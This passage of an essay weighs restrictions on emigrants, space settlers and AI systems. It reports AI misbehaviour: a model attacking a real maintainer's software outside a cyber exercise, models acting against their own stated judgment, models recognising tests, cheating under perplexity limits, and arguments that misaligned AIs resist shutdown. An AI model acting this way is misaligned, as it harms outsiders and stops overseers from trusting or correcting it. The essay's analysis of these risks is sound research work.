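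The idea appears briefly in the space supplement to AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests that such an AI could stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought extends the AI's duties to preventing disasters that spread between stars and the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale.

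Forethought starts by assuming that defence will probably beat attack. That would be good for peace, but it also means that nobody could force a dangerous settlement to stop. News of a crime in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive, and nobody could punish someone for destroying the universe. Enforcement would therefore have to be local and take place before the crime.

Ćirković compared the communication delays between neighbouring stars, which would last years or decades, to those in ancient empires. Forethought cites research by Kevin Kohler which found that empires held together with delays of up to about three months. By that standard, a government on Earth could not keep control of a settlement at even the nearest star.

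The nightwatchman would keep enough power to defeat anyone in its system. It would monitor heavy industry, computing and the creation of other superintelligent AIs, and would block any probe that tried to leave without a copy of itself. It could also prevent the kind of wasteful races Hanson described. Settlers who wanted a binding agreement with people at another star could ask the nightwatchmen at both stars to enforce it, and the nightwatchmen might collect taxes for common purposes. Otherwise, settlers would govern themselves. The rules could change in response to votes or new scientific discoveries, at least while the settlements were close enough to communicate.

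A nightwatchman would have to be aboard the first probe that could win a race for resources or found a colony able to trigger a disaster, because one sent later might never catch up. Slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves pose no such danger and would not need one.

Britain's Punishment Act of 1836 also applied the law to emigrants after they left, but it provided no constables to enforce it. Under Forethought's proposal, an enforcement system would travel with the settlers, and they could not remove it. Hardly any settlers could escape the law, but it would also bind their descendants, who never agreed to it.

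Forethought lists several drawbacks:

- The rules might be impossible to correct. If they were too broad, they could prevent moral progress, and if they were too narrow, someone would find a way around them.
- All the nightwatchmen might share a fault. Different designs would avoid this, but each new design would add to the chance that at least one was defective.
- Surveillance would have to be extensive, and some people would value a life under it less.

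The second drawback is that each nightwatchman would have to be almost perfectly reliable, which follows from the same calculation as Stone's argument. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all settlements and all future time, to be far below one. With 100 million systems over a billion years, each nightwatchman's chance of failing in a given year would have to be far below one in 10^17. Forethought hopes backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could achieve this, but admits nobody can do it today.

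To limit the third, Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the settled galaxies too far apart to affect each other. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could no longer reach the others. Most future lives might come after the shutdown, so only a small share of people would live under surveillance. People living after the shutdown would have no protection against a local ruler who wanted to make them suffer.

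Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, and says that without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow rules, "we would probably oppose it". The condition matters because an AI that could defeat everyone in its system and use its power as it liked would dominate the settlers from the first day, even if it never harmed them. A provable limit on what the AI could do would remove most of that objection, although the settlers would still have to trust whoever wrote the rules.

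Until somebody can provide that guarantee, the proposal would in effect delay expansion. Forethought accepts that launches might have to wait while people settle the rules and learn which disasters are possible. A commenter on the forum version of *A nightwatchman on every probe* thinks people should use that time to experiment as well as reflect. They could increase each person's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat, instead of giving everyone a share of the universe at once. After about seven more steps they would reach the full output of the Sun, and they would learn what to guard against while everyone was still close enough to stop.

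## Advanced AI systems

Forethought's plan for settling other stars would rely on a superintelligent AI to keep order among human settlers. But many people who build AI worry that nobody could control such an AI, and some of them want to restrict AI before it becomes that powerful.

An AI system can leave its developer by copying itself onto computers the developer does not control, while the original stays in place. Developers try to prevent this, and they try to stop AI systems from gathering money or computing power for themselves and from acting without supervision. Since late November 2026, leading AI companies have also been arguing about a fourth restriction, on how capable the systems may become.

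All four restrictions rely on a prediction that a sufficiently capable system would come to dominate people. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain the usual reasoning in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Nobody knows how to train a system to reliably pursue the goals its makers want, so some systems will probably be "misaligned", meaning they pursue other goals. People would want to switch such a system off or retrain it. Either would stop it from achieving its goals, whatever they were, so it would have a reason to resist, and power would help it do so.

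An AI could dominate people without having bad intentions. If it ran the electricity grid and nobody could overrule it, it would dominate them even if it treated them well.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, similarly wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

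To decide when a model has reached a limit, Altman and Brockman suggested using *perplexity* alongside other tests. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how badly it does this:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which carries the same information.

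Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks, which can make it much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

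| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

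Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would add tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

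*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat under such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give every Z in a text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or somebody broke it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support a limit, because even a temporary delay gives time for safety work and a poor standard can be improved later. Supporting a limit seems right as long as nobody treats a perplexity score that indicates low capability as proof that a model is safe.

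Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law instead, under which public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model, and companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A voluntary limit without enforcement has the weakness Hanson found in agreements to expand slowly into space, because the company that ignores it determines how fast development goes.

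### How far an AI system resembles an emigrant

A limit on capability prevents a system from existing, so no system loses a freedom it already had. The limit harms the developers and anyone who would have benefited from the system, such as a patient waiting for a treatment it might have helped to find.

The other three restrictions apply to AI systems that already exist, but it is uncertain whether they harm those systems. A person who cannot emigrate loses the life they hoped to lead abroad, whereas an AI might pursue computing power the way a chess program pursues checkmate and be no worse off when it fails. If AI systems do have interests, freedom might serve some of those interests, but nobody has a reliable way to find out. The treaty right to leave covers only human beings.

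Developers also build the systems they restrict and try to shape those systems' aims, which no government can properly do to an emigrant. When training works, it is milder than confinement. But building and training a system also makes the developer partly responsible for the danger it poses. Oberman argued that East Germany could not justify the Berlin Wall by pointing to harms that its own misrule had produced. A company that has to confine a dangerous system it trained is in a similar position, since it could have chosen not to build it. The company can fairly be blamed, but that is a poor reason to release the system, because the people it might harm did not create the danger.

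Wrongly restricting an AI system is also easier to correct than wrongly letting one spread. A developer can store a restricted system and run it again years later, whereas a football supporter wrongly kept from a World Cup cannot attend it later. But if a dangerous system has spread copies of itself across the world, it may be impossible to recall them.

Developers can test copies of an AI system, which is the biggest difference from human emigrants, whose future conduct nobody can test. A developer can put the same system in the same simulated situation hundreds of times, change one fact, and see what it does without anyone getting hurt. It is also fairer to judge a copy by what an identical copy did than to judge a person by what a relative did. But the same model can act differently from one run to the next, so testing shows how often it behaves a certain way, not what it will certainly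 do. A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

### What models said and what they did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately left on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and in its reasoning it treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

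The institute's researchers then replayed the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They started just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it directly about the attack. After about four additions, the model usually said when asked that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even after sixteen, it attacked in every run in which it continued the task. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

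Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Human interviews can mislead in the same way. Martin Couture-Rouleau suggested to Canadian police that he wanted to turn his life around, and killed a soldier eleven days later. The police could not repeat those days to test his answer, but the institute could compare a model's answers with its conduct in the same circumstances. It therefore learned that the answers were a poor guide before anyone else relied on them.

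To find out how common such behaviour was, the researchers built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The rate was 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, a later version, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become safer or had simply become better at recognising a test.

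A model can also look worse than it is when it suspects that a scenario is fake. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra concluded in its written reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought real people were at risk. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, so they are some evidence of a problem.

Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. A model that behaves well in 300 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Over a million similar tasks, it would fail about 10,000 times.

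None of these attacks was an attempt to gain power over people. Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely cause is training that favours completing tasks, though they had little direct evidence about how the companies trained the models. A system that ignores the interests of outsiders in its way is dangerous, but to dominate people it would also need to gain lasting control and be able to defend it.

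### Safe because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. It said its assessment was limited partly because its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and their abilities might change suddenly as they grew.

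In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the models' training and Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

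A forecast that an AI system will do little harm because its abilities are limited goes out of date as those abilities grow, just as a Martian colony would stop being harmless once it could survive without supplies from Earth. This may already be happening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

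The METR reviews support the idea behind Altman and Brockman's proposal, though perplexity alone is a poor measure. If evaluators can judge a model's abilities better than they can predict its choices, an agreement that limits ability has stronger evidence behind it than one that relies on good intentions.

### Trade instead of restraint

Salib and Goldstein would also prefer to delay powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that a ban would work worldwide. They therefore ask how people and misaligned AIs could avoid fighting.

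They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. "Attacking" here means trying to destroy or permanently disable the other side. The table ranks each side's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the people's outcome listed first. This ranking is the same in any prisoner's dilemma.

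| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the AI holds back, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 2 by attacking and 1 by holding back. The AI's payoffs are the same, so both sides attack and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Threatening to punish the AI for attacking does not deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off and has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be switched off would not reliably prevent an attack either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it, and such a right benefits the AI only by making people worse off.

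Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. For example, an AI could supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. Both sides would benefit from each deal, and would lose all future deals if they went to war.

Suppose that future trade is worth an extra T to each side, and treat the numbers in the table as amounts. Peace is now worth 3 + T. If T is greater than 1, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it. A side that expects an attack should still attack first, so the choice depends on trust. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

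p × T > 1

If trade is worth 10, holding back is the better choice for each side as long as it believes there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the other will hold back too. This supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal, but it depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than a war in which both sides attack. Trade makes peace more attractive, but it does not reduce the harm of holding back and being attacked. If that outcome meant extinction and scored −100 instead of 1, people would need to be about 92 per cent confident that the other side would hold back.

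One objection is that AIs may eventually have little use for human work. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better at some valuable tasks, and that trade can benefit both sides even if AIs are better at everything. An AI that is a hundred times better than a person at research but only twice as good at cleaning gains by paying the person to clean. Trade is then better for the AI than doing everything itself, but it might gain still more by taking the land and energy that people use. As human work becomes less valuable to AIs, T falls for them, and the original dilemma returns once T is below 1.

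The proposal would also relax one of the restrictions meant to prevent domination, since an AI that can own property can accumulate resources. After years of profitable trade, it might be much more likely to win a war. The timing of the rights therefore matters, because the AI may decide to attack before people grant them, but granting them too early may help a weak system become dangerous.

It is also unclear whether AIs would trust the law. A parliament that lets them own property could later confiscate it. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would lose valuable trade if the property were confiscated, which gives AIs some reassurance. But governments have often seized the property of productive minorities, even at a cost to their own economies.

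### Whether safety measures could wrong AI systems

Salib and Goldstein defend these rights for the sake of human safety, though they think the rights would also protect any AI that has wellbeing. Other writers ask directly whether measures to keep people safe could wrong AI systems.

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that there is a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, alter their values and shut them down. Doing these things to a person would raise serious ethical questions, and some of the same questions might arise for an AI with moral status, meaning one whose interests matter for its own sake. Long, Sebo and Sims do not claim to know that any AI has this status. They recommend looking for measures that serve both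 safety and welfare, and preparing for cases where the two conflict.

In the UK institute's replays, researchers placed copies of a model in false situations and read its written reasoning. They could hardly have found any other way that its answers differed from its conduct. If the model has interests, the tests could harm them, but they protect people who never agreed to take a risk.

Some restrictions on AI systems are easier to reconcile with the systems' welfare than others. A system with an interest in not suffering does not necessarily have an interest in copying itself or acquiring more computers, so a developer could refuse to let it expand while still avoiding tests that might distress it. Preventing domination by AI systems mostly requires limiting their power, which need not make their existence unpleasant.

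Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He expects that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

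Even if Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, he could be right about control, since a model trained to value its own welfare might treat being switched off as an injury and resist it. But his argument is mainly about what developers teach their models, and a company could avoid treating a model cruelly without teaching it to defend its own interests. Disregarding a system's interests may also be dangerous, because in Salib and Goldstein's model, a system that expects people to disregard its interests completely has little reason to cooperate.

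The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has proposed avoiding the conflict by removing the features of AI systems that might give them a claim to rights. In *AI #197*, thezvi objects that this would make the systems less capable and less aligned, and would set them against people. He suggests not building such systems, or looking for a different design.

Developers could test part of this disagreement by training otherwise similar models with and without the idea that their welfare matters, and comparing how readily each accepts correction. They would also have to check whether the models had guessed the purpose of the experiment.

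## How well such harm can be predicted

Police who take a football supporter's passport predict what one man will do over the next few weeks, while Deudney predicts what the descendants of people who have not yet left Earth will do over several centuries. Both predictions are used to support a restriction, but the evidence for them is very different.

Courts that ban supporters rely mainly on an individual's record. Las Casas and Stockenström relied on the record of a group, and expected the next conquistadors or frontier farmers to behave like the last ones. Police looking for would-be foreign fighters paid close attention to stated intentions. Deudney argues largely by historical analogy, while Hanson and Stone use models of a future that nobody has observed. (People who evaluate AI systems have an unusual advantage, since they can create a record by testing copies.)

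An individual's record is easier to check and dispute than a group's record or stated intentions. A group's record can be accurate for the group as a whole but misleading about most of its members. This is a serious problem for a passport officer, who has to decide about one traveller, but it mattered little to Las Casas, because an expedition could enslave a province even if many of its soldiers were reluctant. Stated intentions are specific to the person, but people lie, change their minds or do not yet know what they will do. Retief promised in writing that the Boer emigrants would take nobody's property, and hardly any of the jihadists who later attacked the West were planning to when they left home.

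### A good test for a rare harm

Even a good test can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if the harm is rare enough. Suppose that 10,000 people want to leave, and officials have a test that catches 90 per cent of those who would do serious harm. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who would in fact do harm, and Bayes' rule gives it as

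PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous people the test catches, and f is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. With a base rate of 1 in 9, the highest estimate for foreign fighters who came back to attack, the result is

PPV = (0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.05 × 8/9) = 0.1 / 0.144 ≈ 0.69

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it is

PPV = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.0009 / 0.05085 ≈ 0.018

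The same calculation in numbers of people looks like this:

| Of 10,000 would-be leavers | Base rate 1 in 9 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Would do harm | 1,111 | 10 |
| Would do harm, and held back | 1,000 | 9 |
| Harmless, but held back | 444 | 500 |
| Would do harm, but allowed to go | 111 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 69 per cent | 2 per cent |

In the first case, about seven in ten of the people held back would have done harm, and holding back the other three would have prevented none. In the second, officials would hold back about 55 harmless people for each dangerous one, so a person who failed the test would still be 98 per cent likely to be harmless, even though the test is a good one.

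Someone who fails the test in the second case is still about 18 times as likely to do harm as the average leaver, which might justify a closer look at him. But for even half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,100 harmless people.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes the same point about using lie detectors to find spies among employees. In its example, reported by CBS News, ten of 10,000 workers are spies. If the test were set to catch eight of them, about 1,600 innocent workers would also fail.

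### The patients New York had to move

Predictions that a confined person is dangerous usually cannot be tested, but a ruling by the United States Supreme Court made it possible to test hundreds of them at once. Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a sentence for assault in New York when officials moved him to a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners. His sentence ended in December 1961, but the state kept him there because its psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, partly because he had not had the jury trial that the state's mental health law allowed other people.

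New York then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 civil ones. The civil hospitals expected trouble, so they set up secure wards and offered their staff judo training, precautions that the psychiatrist Jonas Rappeport recalled in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"* as "all for naught".

Steadman (1973), who worked for the state's mental health department, reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that over the next four years about 20 per cent of the patients were recorded as assaulting someone, in hospital or outside, and only 26 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital. He also followed a sample of 121 patients who had returned to the community at some point. Police arrested 21 of them, and courts convicted nine, mostly of minor offences.

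Psychiatrists had judged all these people too dangerous for a civil hospital. If they were predicting that each person would assault somebody, they were wrong in four out of five cases, though a fifth is not a trivial share.

The psychiatrists greatly overestimated how risky this group was, but they do seem to have had some idea of who was riskier. Steadman compared the group with 359 patients whom they had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling, and only 6 per cent of those patients had a recorded assault. Age explains some of the difference, because the approved patients were about ten years older at transfer.

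Steadman had little success identifying the dangerous patients, even in hindsight. Those who went back to a secure hospital were younger and scored higher on a scale of past criminality, averaging 9.2 out of 15 against 6.0 for all the men. But more than 90 per cent of the patients who scored nine or more never went back.

These patients were unusual in ways that limit the comparison with emigrants. Their average age was 47, they had already spent about 14 years in secure hospitals, and at the end of the study half were still in civil hospitals, where staff could watch them. Rappeport thought the predictions might once have been accurate but had gone out of date, since people become less violent as they age. That is a reason to review long restrictions regularly, because a prediction that was sound when a man was 30 may no longer hold when he is 45.

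A much more recent study in California had results similar to Baxstrom's, which suggests that the problem may not be limited to old-fashioned psychiatry. Many American states can keep sex offenders locked up after their sentences end if they are likely to offend again. Lave and Zimring (2018), in *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, describe a study of men who had all the risk factors for this kind of detention but went free without treatment. Within 4.8 years, police had arrested 6.5 per cent of them for a new sex crime. Lave and Zimring say the state's mental health department suppressed the study. Arrests miss many sex crimes, and a study in Washington State found a higher rate, which Lave and Zimring attribute largely to its subjects being younger. Still, 6.5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the legal description of these men as likely to reoffend.

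### Risk assessment tools

Psychiatrists now often use structured tools that combine facts such as age and previous violence into a score or a risk category. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. The tools for predicting violence had classed 92 per cent of those who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64 per cent of those who did not. In the typical sample, 41 per cent of the people rated moderate or high risk went on to be violent, compared with 9 per cent of those rated low risk.

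That 41 per cent depends on a high base rate, since about a third of the people in a typical sample became violent. With the same accuracy and a base rate of 1 in 9, only about 15 per cent of flagged people would be dangerous. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, officials using the tool on 10,000 leavers would hold back about 6,400 people to stop nine. Flagging only the high-risk group would greatly reduce the false positives but miss more dangerous people. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools as the only basis for detaining or releasing anyone. The tools were better at identifying people who were safe to release.

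Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals. They measure a tool's accuracy as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen person who became violent as higher risk than one who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The four tools with enough good evidence to combine scored between 0.64 and 0.72. In the studies that reported the figure, between 30 and 74 per cent of the people flagged as likely to be violent became violent. Almost all the studies had a high risk of bias, and only one checked whether the predicted risks matched the actual rates of violence.

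More complex software has not clearly solved the problem. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 models, which scored from 0.68 to 0.99 on the same scale. The highest scores may not hold up, because only three of the 38 studies tested a model on people from a different place or time. Half the models had fewer than ten violent cases for each variable they used, so many had probably picked up chance patterns in their own data. Fazel is an author of all three reviews, so they are not three independent opinions, though their figures come from well over a hundred studies by other researchers.

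Two of the machine-learning studies predicted extremism. Of the 2,328 people in them, 1,420 (61 per cent) were positive cases. The proportion among people crossing a border is far lower, so a model that performed well on this sample could still be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged there.

Tools designed for violent extremists have even less evidence behind them. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (2025), a systematic review, found 20 studies, none of which scored people first and then tracked what they did. Most took known extremists and checked whether they showed the warning signs. In one case study, an attacker from the "incel" movement (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships) showed 14 of a tool's 18 signs. Such a study cannot measure how many peaceful people would also show 14 signs, which largely determines how many false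 positives the tool produces.

Assessors may disagree on the score. When two experienced researchers used the ERG22+ risk assessment tool on the same 50 cases, their agreement was 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Among 33 trained practitioners who scored two cases, agreement was lower, at 0.47 and 0.59. Two travellers with the same history might therefore get different answers from different officials.

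### Forecasts that reach decades ahead

Ogonah and colleagues found no difference in how well the tools ranked people over periods of up to one year, one to five years, and more than five years. This may be because the tools rely heavily on facts that do not change, such as a conviction in someone's youth. Forecasts about countries become less accurate over longer periods, and forecasts about settlements presumably would too.

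The best evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to specialists in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The specialists estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 or 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change or that part of a country would break away.

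Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by the Brier score,

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, experts scored an average of 0.034 and well-informed non-experts 0.057. When the experts thought a country was more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the non-experts. They forecast about one country a minute, so their results are fair evidence that some long-range forecasting works.

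Expertise did not help in forecasting borders and secession. The experts' average error was 0.097 and the non-experts' was 0.092. Error grew two and a half times as fast with each year as it did for nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether it would keep growing at that rate, but if it did, these forecasts would after about 45 years be no better than always saying 50 per cent. Secession is the closest thing in the study to a settlement breaking away from Earth. The forecasters also tended to underestimate how often borders would change, so not all the errors support letting settlers go.

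The study had only 34 forecasters in 1997, nine of them experts on borders. Its questions were meant to give forecasters a fair chance. They were about things that change slowly and places where trouble was already imaginable, advantages that forecasts about Mars lack.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. For the next ten years, nuclear experts said 5 per cent on average and the others 13 per cent. For the next hundred years they almost agreed, at 40 and 42 per cent. Nobody can finish scoring the hundred-year forecasts until 2097. The experts have done better so far because there has been no nuclear war, but one before 2022 would have put them behind.

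Over much shorter periods too, forecasts generally become more accurate as the event approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found this for both language models and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Some of the models beat the market when the event was further off, but the market was better in the last few hours because it reacted faster to news.

### Centuries without a track record

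Measuring the accuracy of forecasts three hundred years ahead would require forecasts from the 1720s that were precise enough to score now. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too vague to judge right or wrong. Deudney's prediction that settlers will become Earth's rivals is also too vague, since people could disagree about what counts as a rival. A scorable version might be that by 2500 an independent settlement will have killed at least a million people on Earth, but the result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to allow the settlement.

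Las Casas's correct prediction does not help much either, because he predicted that an existing pattern would continue. Nobody has lived on Mars, so a base rate for Bayes' rule would have to come from former colonies. Their records differ widely, and none of them could have destroyed the country it came from.

Hanson's model of the far future avoids some of these difficulties by claiming only that certain assumptions lead to a wasteful race outwards. Readers can check that reasoning, but not whether the assumptions will hold in a million years. Stone's calculation can be done without predicting which settlement will cause a disaster, but it requires a yearly probability for each settlement, which nobody can measure.

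Predictions of peace several centuries from now are just as untested. An argument for restriction therefore has to rest more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on confidence about what will happen.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

More data would improve many of these predictions, but it would not reveal what restricted people would have done if they had been free. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses bail as an example. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have committed none. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that no amount of data on released defendants can show what detained defendants would have done, unless researchers make assumptions about how the two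 groups are related.

An official who learns only from visible mistakes will become stricter over time. After a released man attacks someone, the official will probably stop the next person like him, and will never find out whether that was necessary. Nobody can see when stopping someone prevented harm either, but a government can easily claim that it did, and a harmless person who was stopped cannot prove otherwise.

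The Baxstrom ruling exposed these hidden mistakes because the state had to move everyone, including the patients its psychiatrists would have kept. Differences between decision-makers can also expose some of them. If cases go to judges at random and one judge releases more people than another, researchers can study the extra people the lenient judge released. A government could study exit bans the same way if some officials were stricter than others.

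This fails when everyone making the decision agrees to restrict the same people. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be nobody comparable to follow. A worldwide ban on settling Mars would likewise keep every would-be settler on Earth, so it could last for centuries without producing any evidence about whether it was needed.

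### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also affect whether the harm happens. Care after a cardiac arrest is an extreme case. If doctors expect that a patient will never recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that testing a model only on patients whose outcome doctors observed can therefore be misleading about its accuracy.

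Restricting emigrants can make the prediction come true by giving them a grievance. Some people whom governments stopped from reaching Syria plotted attacks at home instead. Even a small effect could matter in the example with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, where officials hold back 500 harmless people to stop nine dangerous ones. If the ban made 2 per cent of the 500 violent, it would create ten attackers. The officials would then see ten attacks by people their test had flagged, and might conclude that the test worked well.

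Over generations, a policy of restricting settlers could make them hostile, as British restrictions did in America. A government on Earth that treated settlers on Mars as future enemies might give the settlers' children a reason to want weapons.

Precautions can make a sound prediction look wrong. Rappeport suggested that the Baxstrom patients behaved well partly because they dreaded going back to a secure hospital. He also thought that people control themselves better once a professional has told them they are ill or dangerous, though he admitted that this was speculative. If he was right about either, the patients' good behaviour after 1966 does not prove they were harmless when first locked up.

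The forecasters in Tetlock's study overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They may have misjudged the danger, or governments that shared their worries may have reduced it. Libya, one of the countries in the study, gave up its weapons programme in 2003 after negotiations with the United States and Britain.

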